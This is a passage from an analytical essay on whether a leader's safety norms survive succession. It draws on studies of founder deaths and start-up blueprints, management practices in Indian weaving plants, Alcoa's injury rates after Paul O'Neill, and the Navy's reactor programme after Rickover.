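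Exam results would not have shown the change. When Ontario introduced a compulsory literacy test in 2001, Megson's staff coached the pupils likely to fall just short of the pass mark and neglected those who needed the most help. Hargreaves and Fink write that the school's results looked good. A principal at a nearby school had her staff work on literacy with every pupil, and the results were unspectacular at first.

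The older habits that returned at Talisman Park had already outlasted several principals. At Sheldon, a school in New York, an unhelpful norm of teachers resisting the principal became stronger with each succession. One autocratic principal had shut teachers out of decisions, so they turned to their union and fought him over almost everything. The district responded by appointing principals it thought would stand up to the union. Each gave the teachers a new reason to resist, until the school could hardly respond to its pupils' changing needs.

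## What happens in firms after the founder leaves?

A company may close when its founder leaves, unlike a school, which appoints a new head teacher. One of the weaving firms in the Indian management trial was shutting down when Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017, because its owner had died without close male relatives to take over and his widow had decided to sell. The site was worth more as housing. Any careful habits learned there would last only if the weavers took them to other jobs.

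Studies have followed thousands of other firms after a founder, an early employee or a manager left. None measures safety norms directly, but we can learn from them what happens to the people and routines that a safety norm depends on.

### Start-ups change less after a founder dies

A founder may hold a start-up back because he is too attached to his original idea to drop it, or may help it change because only he has enough standing to make everyone else drop it. Minjae Kim and Danny Kim tested this in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* by comparing start-ups whose founder died young with similar ones whose founder lived. They counted a start-up as having changed if it moved to another industry or another place.

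Start-ups that lost a founder were less likely to make a major change. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* describes a sample of 33,000 start-ups between 1990 and 2015, and puts the fall in likelihood at about 24%. Knowledge at Wharton puts it at about 50%. If a start-up would otherwise have had a 10% chance of making a major change, after losing its founder its chance would be 7.6% by the first estimate and 5% by the second. The higher estimate may describe recessions, when, according to Rice Business, start-ups without their founder were up to twice as likely to stay stuck.

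Losing a founder who knew the industry well made less difference, which suggests that experienced founders can also keep a company from changing. Tim Westergren, co-founder of the music service Pandora, refused for years to give up curated radio while Spotify let listeners choose any song. But J. Willard Marriott turned a root beer stand into a restaurant chain and then a hotel company.

The Kims' measure picks up only large, visible moves, so a company that changes less by that measure won't necessarily keep its safety norms. The rocket company could stay in the same town and the same industry while its engineers gradually stopped halting launches. Safety also sometimes requires change. If the company switches to a new fuel, someone has to persuade busy people to rewrite the old checks, and the founder may have been the person best able to do it.

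### Who else leaves

*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* reports that employee turnover also rises significantly after a founder dies, and that it rises more in older and larger start-ups. The paper attributes this to employees and founders adapting to each other over the years, in skills, relationships or culture. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked with the founder for longer and among those of the same sex as the founder.

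The people who had the most time to learn a founder's norms may therefore be among the most likely to leave, even if they all still believe in those norms. An engineer who trusted the founder to protect her may choose to start again elsewhere rather than find out whether the successor will protect her too.

Choi and colleagues examined what a start-up loses when one of its early employees dies. They matched roughly 25,000 US start-ups where a member of the first-year team had died with similar start-ups where no one had. Payroll records don't identify founders, so in corporations they counted the three highest earners in the first year as founders, provided they were there from the start. They called everyone else who worked there in the first year an early joiner.

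| Who died | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|
| A founder | Larger losses than for an early joiner, and a sharp early drop in the chance of survival |
| An early joiner | Employment and revenue about 6% lower, with no recovery after ten years |
| Someone hired in the second year | A small decline that reversed within two to three years |

The difference between the last two rows is striking because the two groups may have joined only months apart. Choi and colleagues attribute it to organisation capital, meaning a company's own norms, routines, business practices and unwritten knowledge. They argue that the first team creates much of this and carries it in their heads, so hiring a replacement doesn't restore it. Consistent with this, early joiners mattered more relative to founders in small teams, where each person would hold a larger share of the company's knowledge.

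The definition of organisation capital includes norms, but Choi and colleagues had no data on them. They inferred the loss from employment and revenue, and an early joiner might be hard to replace because she knew the customers rather than because she passed on norms. If their explanation also holds for safety, the rocket company should worry about losing not only the founder but also its twelfth employee, who watched the founder halt the first launch.

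### How the Norwegian result reversed

Hans Hvide's early study of Norwegian firms, which Lien described in 2008, suggested that founders matter mainly for finding an opportunity and starting the firm, and that someone else could then run it about as well.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), Hvide's later paper with Sascha Becker, reached the opposite conclusion. It used records of 16,127 Norwegian firms in which one person initially owned more than half the shares. In 205 of them, that person died before the end of 2010. The death reduced the firm's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled its chance of bankruptcy. Four or five years after the death, the firms showed no sign of catching up, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery.

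They also checked whether the damage came from losing a founder or from having to change leaders suddenly. A chief executive's death did much more harm if that person had founded the firm, so the disruption of a sudden handover can't be the whole explanation. The effects were weaker in firms more than seven years old, and they found none in the largest fifth of their sample. Even those firms were mostly small, since the next fifth down had only five to eight employees.

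Becker and Hvide say they circulated results from a pilot study under an earlier title, and Lien had probably read that paper. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), strengthened the new result. It covers nearly 1,500 deaths, and among larger start-ups a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average. According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the records covered 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and anyone who held at least 10% of a firm at the start counted as a founder. The early finding that founders' deaths hardly matter should now carry little weight, at least for young firms.

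Established companies may do better after their founder leaves. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study by Johnson and others of 53 listed American companies, in which share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Investors apparently thought that some founders had stayed too long. The rise in price doesn't show that they expected the company to remain as careful about safety. If a founder had been willing to lose customers for the sake of safety, shareholders might have welcomed a successor who wasn't.

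Deliberate replacement can also turn out better than sudden death. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) finds that replacing a founder improved performance at start-ups with venture capital. A simple comparison shows start-ups doing worse after a replacement, but struggling companies are more likely to replace their founders in the first place. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which limit where executives can work next. The changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, for reasons unrelated to how any one start-up was doing.

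This is compatible with the Norwegian findings. Investors who replace a founder can choose when to do it and look for someone with the skills the company lacks, whereas a family that has just lost its main earner can't do either. But a company could lose its safety norm even in a well-planned succession, particularly if the investors chose the successor to speed things up.

### The founder's blueprint

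Founders also influence a firm through early decisions about what sort of people to hire and how to manage them. In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford asked the founders of young technology companies in Silicon Valley whether they had begun with a model of the organisation in mind. They asked the current chief executives a similar question about the present.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, sorted founders' answers by what would keep employees at the company, how the company would select them, and how it would control their work. There were 36 possible combinations, but most founders' answers came close to one of five, called blueprints.

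| Blueprint | Why people stay | What the company looks for | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | Fit with the company's values | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
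| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss's direct oversight |

Engineering was the most common, with about a third of founders. Another 30% had something in mind that fitted none of the five.

A safety norm would probably take a different form under each blueprint. In an autocracy, a decision to halt a launch stands because the boss is watching, so the norm is close to a personal rule. In a bureaucracy, it stands because the procedure allows it. In a commitment company, engineers back each other because the company hired people who would, and a successor who starts hiring for speed could weaken the norm without changing any written procedures.

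The researchers measured how far each company had departed from its founder's blueprint by counting which of the three elements had changed. For 101 companies, they also had figures on how many employees left each year between 1991 and 1995. Turnover averaged 13% a year, but it was higher where the blueprint had changed. Their simplest model predicts the square root of turnover, starting at 2.594 and adding 0.660 for each changed element:

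no change: 2.594² ≈ 7%

all three elements changed: (2.594 + 3 × 0.660)² ≈ 21%

The correct difference is about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues reported only about 4 because they squared the increase alone instead of squaring each prediction and then subtracting, so their finding is considerably stronger than they reported. The effect remained when they accounted for factors such as the company's age, size and industry.

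A company that loses 13% of its employees each year still has 57% of the original group after four years, while one that loses 26% a year has 30%. A newcomer at the second company has far fewer people to learn the old norm from.

Most of those who left also seem to have been long-serving employees. For each element that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years at the company was nearly 5 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the last six months was about 5 points higher. This held even among companies with similar recent turnover. Baron and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they knew how long the remaining employees had worked at each company but not who had left.

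A successor may find it harder to introduce formal procedures than the founder would have at the start. Turnover usually rose when companies became bureaucracies later on, but in companies that had been bureaucracies from the start it was no higher than under other stable blueprints. This surprised the researchers, because Silicon Valley's engineers were reputed to hate bureaucracy. One founder who started this way wrote an employee handbook and introduced written performance reviews in the company's first year, well before it needed them. Few companies in the study had started as bureaucracies, so the finding is only a modest reason to write safety procedures early.

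### Changing the leader or changing the blueprint

A change of chief executive was also associated with higher employee turnover, but most of this link disappeared once Baron and colleagues took account of changes to the blueprint. Among companies with turnover data, 57% of those still run by their founder had kept the blueprint intact, compared with 23% of those run by a non-founder. Employees therefore seem to have reacted more to the changes that followed the founder's departure than to the departure itself.

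A founder who stays can also abandon the blueprint. When the blueprint had changed a lot, turnover was, if anything, slightly higher with the first chief executive still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who abandons the blueprint reminds employees daily of promises they thought they had been given. The statistical evidence for this is weak, but the explanation fits the engineer's problem. If she joined because the founder promised to protect people who report hazards, she may feel more betrayed when the founder punishes someone for reporting one than when a stranger does.

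The Stanford researchers later compared the two kinds of change directly in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006). They tracked companies from the same project until June 2001. Their analysis of failure covered 154 companies, and their analysis of market value covered 42 that had since gone public.

| | Chance that the company failed | Growth in market value |
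|---|---|---|
| The blueprint changed | Higher | Slower |
| An outsider replaced the founder as chief executive | Little different | Slower |

Hannan and colleagues see this as support for Weber's view that a leader's principles can become part of an organisation's routine. In their account, a change in principles matters most, and a company can keep its principles under a new leader. Sematech's experience after Robert Noyce died suggests the same.

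Cause and effect are harder to separate here than in the studies of deaths. Founders described their original plans years afterwards, and the researchers couldn't tell exactly when a blueprint had changed. A company that was already losing staff might have changed its blueprint to stop them leaving. A board also can't easily replace the chief executive without changing the blueprint, because it often hires an outsider to run the company differently. A promise to keep the founder's blueprint may have little effect if the new chief executive's bonus depends on abandoning it.

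### Founders with a cause

Some founders care more about a cause than about profit, and a founder who puts safety above all else may be one of them. *Survival beyond succession?* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004) examines what happened to organisations when such founders left, using magazines founded in the United States between 1741 and 1861. In this period of religious revivals and political upheaval, readers expected magazines to take sides.

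Haveman and Khaire predicted that magazines with stronger ideologies would be more likely to fail after their founders left, because a zealous founder is hard to replace with someone equally zealous. They found that ideology strongly affected the link between a founder's departure and failure. It also affected how much the founder's job and the backing of another organisation mattered.

Haveman and Khaire's reasoning about founders' jobs is useful for safety. A magazine's editor chose the articles and so shaped what the magazine stood for, while its publisher handled money and printing. A founder who did only one of these jobs had to find someone for the other, and would probably pick a person with similar beliefs who could carry on after the founder left. A founder who did both had less need to recruit an ally. Similarly, a founder of the rocket company who is also its head of launch safety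 may leave behind nobody senior who shares his priorities. They also expected a sympathetic outside organisation to help, partly by finding a successor who believed in the cause.

But a magazine that gave up its cause after losing its founder, such as an abolitionist magazine that turned to fashion, would still count as a survivor. Likewise, if a study measures only whether companies stay open, a company that stops being careful after its founder leaves may look like a successful succession, at least for a few years.

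### What lasted in the weaving plants

The Indian management trial comes closer to measuring norms, because Bloom and colleagues recorded which of 38 practices each plant followed, in areas such as maintenance, stock and quality. The treated plants had received a month of diagnosis and four months of help carrying out the recommendations, while the control plants had received only the diagnosis.

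| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated plants | 25% | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% | 33% |

By the measure of persistence used for the rocket company, the treated plants kept (46 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25), or 60%, of their improvement. They dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they also added a few after 2011, which made up for some of the loss.

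Adjusting for where each plant started, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the trial's effect was 20.6 percentage points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017, a small decline. In the simple averages, however, the gap between the two groups narrowed from 20 points to 14. With so few plants, it is safer to say that a substantial gap remained than that it stayed the same size. The researchers and consultants had written down their predictions before returning, and on average they expected steeper declines. Two of the researchers had worked for a large consulting firm where people generally believed that such improvements last about three years.

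New plant managers accounted for well over half of the practices that the treated plants dropped. In the control plants, a new manager made no clear difference. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the treated plants' practices were too new to be established norms, so they still depended on the manager who introduced them. Other practices lapsed because the directors were busy with something else, such as a property business.

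Fourteen of the 38 practices lasted in every plant that adopted them. The most durable included recording each type of quality defect, tracking old stock, and preventive maintenance. Plants also kept monitoring machine breakdowns and holding meetings with the production team every day. These practices reduced waste or kept the looms running, so managers could soon see the benefit. Practices that many plants had used before the trial were also more likely to last.

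Plants were most likely to drop practices that needed managers' attention every day, such as monitoring defects and meeting to discuss them. A plant could therefore keep recording defects after its managers had stopped discussing them. The rocket company could lose its founder's norm in the same way. Staff would still enter near-misses in a database, and an inspector would find the records complete, but no one would open Monday's meeting by asking about them.

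Many plants also stopped displaying written procedures on the factory floor. Posters, unlike manuals, need someone to replace them when they tear. Of the practices that lasted, preventive maintenance is the closest to a safety norm, and its survival is encouraging. But it probably lasted because a broken loom stops production the same day, whereas a skipped pressure test does not.

Plants that the consultants had never worked in caught up if they belonged to a treated firm. By 2017 they used 47% of the practices, about the same as the treated plants, because directors had copied what worked from one plant to another. Few practices had spread between firms. A careful plant can therefore be a useful model for the rest of its company while the directors remain. The same families stayed in charge of most of these firms, so the trial is evidence about what happens when consultants and plant managers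 leave. A change of owner might have been more disruptive.

### Routines without the people who understood them

The Kims found that start-ups change less after losing a founder, while Baron and colleagues found that companies no longer run by a founder had usually changed more. The two studies measured different kinds of change, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The Kims counted moves to a new industry or place, while Baron and colleagues looked at how companies hired and managed people. A company could easily stay in the same business and town while becoming a very different place to work. The Kims also studied sudden deaths, whereas many of the new chief executives in Baron and colleagues' Silicon Valley companies probably arrived because somebody wanted a change.

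Together, the studies suggest how a company could keep its routines and still become less safe. Suppose the rocket company's founder dies. Five years later, it still launches from the same site, and the launch director still asks whether each engineer is "go" or "no go". But the early engineers who knew why the checklist includes a question about a particular valve have left. The company then buys an engine whose valves fail in a different way. The engineers answer the old question correctly and launch, although the question doesn't cover the new kind of failure.

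No study has followed a company through all of these steps. The evidence on early employees comes from American payroll records, and that on routines from weaving plants near Mumbai. The researchers also did not test whether the companies that lost the most long-serving staff were the slowest to adapt. Newcomers might notice a problem with the new engine because nobody had taught them to trust the old checklist.

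The danger should be greater where the technology changes quickly. A weaving plant can use the same maintenance schedule for years because its looms stay much the same. A company that replaces its main product every few months has to keep working out what precautions it needs, and a successor who preserves the founder's checks may be left with checks designed for a product the company no longer makes.

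## Did safety hold at Alcoa after O'Neill and in the nuclear Navy after Rickover?

Alcoa, an American aluminium company, has injury figures from after its leader left, which the studies of start-ups and weaving plants lack. Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987 and made safety his first priority, and the company kept publishing its injury rate under his successors. The US Navy's reactor programme had an even more dominant leader in Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built it and ran it for more than three decades. When he retired in 1982, the president turned much of Rickover's personal power into the legal powers of an office.

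### What O'Neill did at Alcoa

Alcoa had tried to improve safety before O'Neill arrived, with little success. Bill O'Rourke, who headed its safety department three times, describes the earlier attempts in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012). The company had appointed a safety chief, issued a policy signed by its top 12 officers, and trained everyone.

O'Neill opened every meeting with safety, including board and shareholder meetings. According to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), he gave workers his home phone number and told them to call if their managers didn't fix a hazard. He threatened to fire any finance employee who calculated how much money safety saved, because he wanted people to value safety for human reasons. An 18-year-old worker died after jumping over a barrier to free a jammed machine while two supervisors watched. O'Neill told a roomful of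 executives, "We killed him."

A successor could easily have dropped all of these habits, but O'Neill also made much of his attention to safety a duty for other people.

| What O'Neill wanted | The system he set up | What happened to it later |
|---|---|---|
| To know about every serious injury | Plant managers reported each one within 24 hours, with its cause and what they had done about it | O'Rourke still described it as current practice in 2012 |
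| To see the figures for any plant | A data system covered every location | The company put its live injury rate on its public website in 2003 |
| To check what managers told him | Safety audits had the same standing as financial ones | A board committee of outside directors was reviewing the results in 2001 |

At first, only O'Neill received the 24-hour reports. When he asked his senior managers about an injury from the day before, they didn't know what he meant, so he had the reports sent to them too. Audits gave managers another reason to pay attention. By O'Rourke's account, anyone who failed one had to explain it to the board, and anyone who failed two lost their job.

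O'Neill also required Alcoa's plants worldwide to count injuries by American rules, even where local law was laxer, and to include contractors. Many managers complained, because their injury rates went up immediately.

### The injury rate when he left

Alcoa mainly measured safety by its lost-workday rate, the number of injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day, per 200,000 hours worked (roughly what 100 full-time workers do in a year). In June 1987 the rate was 1.86, already far below the US average of 5.0, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013).

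Accounts disagree about the rate at the end of O'Neill's time. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) gives 0.23, while a chart that O'Neill showed an audience in March 2001 ended at 0.14. The company reported 0.16 for 2001, so safety got slightly worse after he left if the 0.14 figure is right, but a good deal better if 0.23 is.

Company documents largely settle which rate applies to O'Neill's last year at Alcoa. He handed over as chief executive to Alain Belda in May 1999 but stayed as chairman until December 2000. Alcoa's *2002 Sustainability Report* gives a rate of 0.18 for that year. The 0.14 on his chart was for February 2001, after he had left to become US Treasury secretary, and a rate from so early in the year may differ from the full-year rate. The 0.23 may be for 1999, his last year as chief executive, but EHS Today links it only to his 13-year tenure as a whole.

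| Year | Lost-workday rate | Deaths of employees and contractors | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (June) | 1.86 | – | O'Neill |
| 1992 | about 0.8 | – | O'Neill |
| 2000 | 0.18 | 9 | Belda, with O'Neill as chairman |
| 2001 | 0.16 | 1 | Belda |
| 2002 | 0.15 | 2 | Belda |
| 2003 | 0.12 | 4 | Belda |
| 2004 | 0.09 | 3 | Belda |
| 2005 | – | 6 | Belda |
| 2006 | – | 6 | Belda |
| 2008 | – | 5 | Belda, then Klaus Kleinfeld |
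| 2012 | about 0.13 | – | Kleinfeld |
| 2013 | 0.09 | 0 | Kleinfeld |

The two approximate rates come from percentage changes. In September 2003, Alcoa (2003) announced a rate of 0.121, an 85% improvement since 1992, so the 1992 rate was about 0.8 (0.121 ÷ 0.15). EHS Today's *Alcoa Reports ‘Safest, Most Environmentally Efficient Year on Record’* gives a 31% fall to 0.09 in 2013, so the 2012 rate was about 0.13.

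Four years after O'Neill left, the company had kept 105% of the improvement made under him, or (1.86 − 0.09) ÷ (1.86 − 0.18). Using 0.14 or 0.23 instead of 0.18 for his last year gives 103% or 109%, so the disagreement about that figure hardly affects persistence. But when the original improvement is this large, persistence is a poor way to detect a later decline in safety. If the rate had doubled to 0.36 after he left, persistence would still have been 89%.

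Alcoa's yearly rate halved between 2000 and 2004. It fell by a third from 2000 to 2003, while the average for US manufacturing fell by 20%, from 2.0 to 1.6. The improvement then seems to have levelled off, since Alcoa's rate in 2013 was the same as in 2004.

O'Neill had said he would consider himself a success if injury rates kept falling long after he left. By that standard he did well for at least four years. No later chief executive could have matched the earlier fall from an injury rate of 1.86, because the rate was already so low.

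Alcoa's business also struggled in 2001, Belda's first year without O'Neill. In his letter to shareholders for that year, Belda reported that profits had fallen from $1.48 billion to $908 million and that the company was cutting about 10,000 jobs and permanently closing 18 sites. Safety held up even though managers were under pressure to save money, which might be expected to weaken a norm. But the closures alone could have lowered the injury rate if the sites were old and dangerous.

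### Injuries at the plants Alcoa bought

The official rates for 2000 and 2001 make those years look better than they were. In May and June 2000, Alcoa took over three large companies, Reynolds, Cordant and Howmet, according to its *Form 10-K* (2001). Belda's letter says the 2001 rate of 0.16 excludes recent acquisitions. Alcoa also published the number of lost-workday injuries each year, so we can roughly estimate the rate with the new plants included.

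| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Lost-workday injuries | 367 | 417 | 212 |
| Employees | 142,000 | 129,000 | 127,000 |
| Injuries per 100 employees | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

In 2001, the rate for the whole company may have been about twice the published rate. By 2002 the two were nearly equal, probably because Alcoa had started counting the acquired plants and those plants had become safer. Belda wrote that Alcoa had intensified its efforts to bring them up to its usual level.

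This calculation is rough because it uses the number of employees instead of hours worked, and the injuries may include contractors. The rise from 0.26 to 0.32 may be only because the new plants counted for part of 2000 and all of 2001. But total recordable injuries, which include less serious ones, follow the same pattern. They work out at 3.8 per 100 employees in 2001, against a published rate of 2.55, and at 2.3 in 2002, against a published 2.22.

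O'Rourke remembers a "little blip" in the lost-workday rate when O'Neill left, and says Belda was "very livid" until managers brought it back down. The published annual rates show no such rise, so he may be remembering one at the acquired plants or one that lasted only a few months.

If the acquired plants did improve this quickly, that is some of the best evidence from Alcoa that a norm can spread to people who never worked under the leader. Most of the plants' employees would have known O'Neill for a few months at most, and only as a distant chairman. Alcoa as a whole had 83,628 more employees in 2003 than in 1992, so at least two thirds of its workforce had joined in between. Unlike the participants in the dark-room experiments, these newcomers had managers who would hear from headquarters the day after an injury.

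### Deaths and less serious injuries

Deaths didn't follow the injury rate. Nine employees and contractors died in 2000, while O'Neill was still chairman, and one in 2001. The number then rose to six in both 2005 and 2006, although the lost-workday rate had fallen to its lowest level a year earlier. Eight of the 12 people who died in those two years were contractors. In Alcoa's *2005 Sustainability Highlights*, the chief executive called the deaths his greatest disappointment of the year.

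The rise suggests that the lost-workday rate was a poor guide to the risk of dying at Alcoa, though such small numbers vary too much by chance to prove that the company had become more dangerous. A company can prevent hundreds of strained backs without making a fall from a roof any less likely. After four people died in 2003, Alcoa said it would work harder to identify unlikely, hard-to-predict events that could be catastrophic.

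The lost-workday rate can also fall without anyone being safer. If a worker breaks a finger on Monday and answers phones on Tuesday, the injury doesn't count towards the rate, because she hasn't missed a day. In 2001, about 6% of recordable injuries at Alcoa led to lost days, compared with 22% in US industry. Alcoa's injuries may have been milder, or it may have found light work for injured people sooner. Its lost-workday rate that year was an eleventh of the national average, but its recordable injury rate was nearly a third.

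The recordable rate also fell, from 2.89 in 2000 to 1.66 in 2003, so the improvement didn't come only from giving injured people light work. But the company acknowledged that no outside body had verified the figures in the 2002 report.

Alcoa's injury rates for 2013 and 2019 can't be compared directly, so the rise from 0.09 to 0.86 doesn't by itself show that safety got worse. The 2019 measure also counts people who came to work but had restricted duties or a different job because of an injury. In addition, the company split in two in 2016, which changed whose injuries it counted.

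### Managers who hid injuries

O'Neill's system relied on managers to report injuries that made them look bad. In the best-known failure, carbon monoxide overcame about 170 people at a plant in Mexico, and the head of that business concealed it. O'Neill learned of the problem when a Benedictine nun told him at the annual shareholders' meeting that his company was hurting people in Mexico. He replied that if this were true, he would have heard about it within 24 hours. He then sent a team to investigate and publicly dismissed the executive, a friend who ran what was then Alcoa's most profitable business.

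A similar case occurred about ten years later, when Klaus Kleinfeld was chief executive. The general manager of an Australian plant, whom Alcoa had recruited as a future leader, told his safety manager not to report every injury. The safety manager called an anonymous company phone line. O'Rourke sent an experienced record-keeper from Tennessee, who found 52 unreported incidents, four of them serious enough to be recordable. The general manager lost his job, and no one had to take the decision to Kleinfeld.

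This is better evidence of a lasting norm than another year of good safety figures. The company gave up a promising manager with strong financial results, and his own superiors removed him, though they first asked O'Rourke whether they had to. He told them that the manager had already fired himself and that 60,000 employees were watching what they did. But O'Rourke is proud of how the case ended, and cases that ended badly are less likely to appear in a talk on business ethics.

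Audits and dismissals changed what people could expect if they kept quiet. The engineer with the cracked fuel tank, who had 2 to gain and 6 to lose by reporting, had a threshold of 75% when silence cost her nothing. Suppose that auditors have a one in five chance of discovering her silence, and that she would then lose 10. Keeping quiet now costs her 2 on average, and the threshold becomes

(6 − 2) ÷ (2 + 6) = 50%

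She would now report the crack to a successor she thinks is 60% likely to back her, whereas before she would have kept quiet. This works only if the auditors are independent of the people they check. At Alcoa, the auditors reported to a committee of outside directors, but the company still ran the audits. In 2001, two groups of nuns who held shares asked the board to review the company's worldwide standards and suggested that independent outside monitors were an important element. Alcoa said the board recommended voting against the proposal because it considered the company's own monitoring effective.

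### Was it the systems or Belda?

Alcoa kept O'Neill's systems, and his successor, Belda, cared about the results. Belda was an insider with about 30 years at the company. He was president for two years before becoming chief executive, and O'Neill stayed on as chairman for another 20 months. If O'Rourke's story about the blip is right, the data system revealed the problem and Belda's anger got it fixed, whereas a less interested chief executive could have seen the same data and done nothing.

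O'Rourke thinks the leader matters most. He says a company needs policies, audits and training, but that these don't work well unless its leader embraces them. Alcoa's history before 1987 supports him, since the company already had a policy and a training programme. But O'Neill expected the process to last "long after they forget who I am". They could both be right if a system needs a committed leader to establish it and only a moderately interested one to keep it going. Alcoa's figures can't test this, because the company doesn't seem to have had an indifferent chief executive during those years.

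### Chief executives and injuries at other companies

The largest relevant study, *Safety in the C-Suite* (2016), suggests that a chief executive can affect front-line injuries through senior managers and supervisors. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr surveyed 2,714 front-line employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers in 54 organisations. Where senior managers thought the chief executive made safety important, supervisors tended to rate safety higher across the organisation. Front-line employees in those organisations reported more support for safety from their supervisors, and employees with more support had fewer injuries.

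This fits O'Neill's approach, since he put pressure on senior managers, who put pressure on plants. But the study compares organisations with different chief executives and doesn't follow any organisation through a change of leader. Its findings could support opposite predictions about what happens when the leader goes. The supervisors usually stay, so they might keep protecting workers for years, or they might follow the new chief executive's example and stop within months.

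Other researchers have linked chief executives' traits to injury rates. If companies with overconfident chief executives have more injuries, the overconfidence might lead them to take risks with safety. Or a board that wants rapid growth might both choose a confident leader and push its factories too hard. Replacing the chief executive would then make little difference while the board stayed the same. Even if the trait does cause injuries, the link shows its effect only while the person is in charge, not how long the effect lasts.

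American workplaces have to keep injury records, so researchers could in principle study departures by combining these with the premature-death design used for founders.

### How Rickover ran the reactor programme

Rickover led the Navy's work on nuclear propulsion from the late 1940s, and the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea under its own power in January 1955. He inspired awe and fear, but he also collected information relentlessly. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, so local managers couldn't filter out bad news. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him about problems with their reactors. At headquarters, he read pink carbon copies of the letters his staff were typing and questioned people about them.

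Rickover also interviewed every officer who applied to the programme. In these notorious interviews, candidates sat on a chair whose front legs he had had shortened, so they kept sliding forward while he questioned them. Because of the interviews, every officer in charge of a reactor knew that Rickover had personally accepted him.

Rickover could defend all this because he didn't depend on the Navy alone. He also held a post in the civilian agency responsible for atomic energy, so an admiral who wanted to overrule him had to deal with both organisations. He had allies in Congress too. After the Navy passed him over for promotion twice in the early 1950s, which would have forced him to retire, senators intervened and he became a rear admiral. He later stayed well beyond the normal retirement age through repeated extensions.

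The same independence made it hard for anyone to correct Rickover. In 1981, the submarine USS La Jolla lost control of its depth during a sea trial that Rickover, then 81, was directing. After he retired, the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

### The order that replaced his personal power

Rickover retired on 31 January 1982. The next day President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which set out the powers of Rickover's successors.

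| What Rickover relied on | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Posts in two government organisations | One director leads the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy |
| Allies in Congress who kept him in his job | An eight-year term, which the heads of the two departments can end early only if they agree |
| A reputation that made senior people listen | Direct access to the heads of both departments |
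| His insistence on overseeing everything | Responsibility for reactors from research and design to disposal, including their safety |
| Personal interviews with officers | A say in choosing, training and assigning the people who run reactors |
| His knowledge of the technology | A requirement that the director have a technical background and experience of naval reactors |

The requirement that two departments agree to dismiss the director is especially important. Suppose a Navy secretary wants submarines back at sea quickly, but the director insists on keeping them in port for repairs. The secretary can't dismiss the director without persuading the energy secretary, who gains nothing from having the submarines back early. The need for this consent protects the director much as the need for a parliament's consent protected a king's lenders.

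A later president could still have revoked the order, but in 1984 Congress wrote it into law, so changing it would require new legislation. That made the office more like an organisation that continues indefinitely.

The order gives a director power but doesn't require the director to use it as Rickover did. A successor could stop reading reports from shipyards without breaking any rule. Later directors kept many of Rickover's methods, including the interviews. The programme had also developed written procedures, examinations and a demanding training system under Rickover, just as Sematech had set its routines before Robert Noyce died. We therefore can't attribute everything that lasted to the order.

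Rickover's successors were also insiders. Kinnaird McKee, Bruce DeMars, Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald, who led the programme in turn until 2012, had all entered it under him. Some directors have not served the full eight years. McKee left after about six, and John Richardson left after less than three to become head of the Navy. William Houston, who took over in 2024, became an officer in 1990, so his generation never served under Rickover. For most of the time since 1982, the programme had both the office set out in law and a leader who had served under Rickover.

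### The safety record since 1982

The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without an accident or a release of radiation that harmed people or the environment. This record is impressive, but the programme largely regulates itself, and no civilian regulator licenses the reactors on its ships.

The accident record doesn't show how much safety changed after Rickover, because there was no reactor accident under him either. Even if the true risk were one accident in every 2,300 reactor-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 7,000. With roughly 100 reactors running, that risk would mean an accident about every 23 years. The programme could therefore have become somewhat more dangerous without a detectable change in the number of accidents.

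The Navy lost two nuclear submarines while Rickover was in charge of their reactors, USS Thresher in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, with 228 people on board in total. It hasn't lost one since. After the Thresher sank, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a separate programme to make sure submarines can keep water out and return to the surface. Much of the credit for the improvement goes to SUBSAFE, and the improvement began well before Rickover left.

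### The comparison with NASA

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had damaged the wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the request. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA's safety staff depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check.

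In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, as Rickover's programme is known, and with SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. It found that Naval Reactors encouraged people to bring bad news and minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. Naval Reactors had also used NASA's 1986 Challenger accident to train more than 5,000 of its own people.

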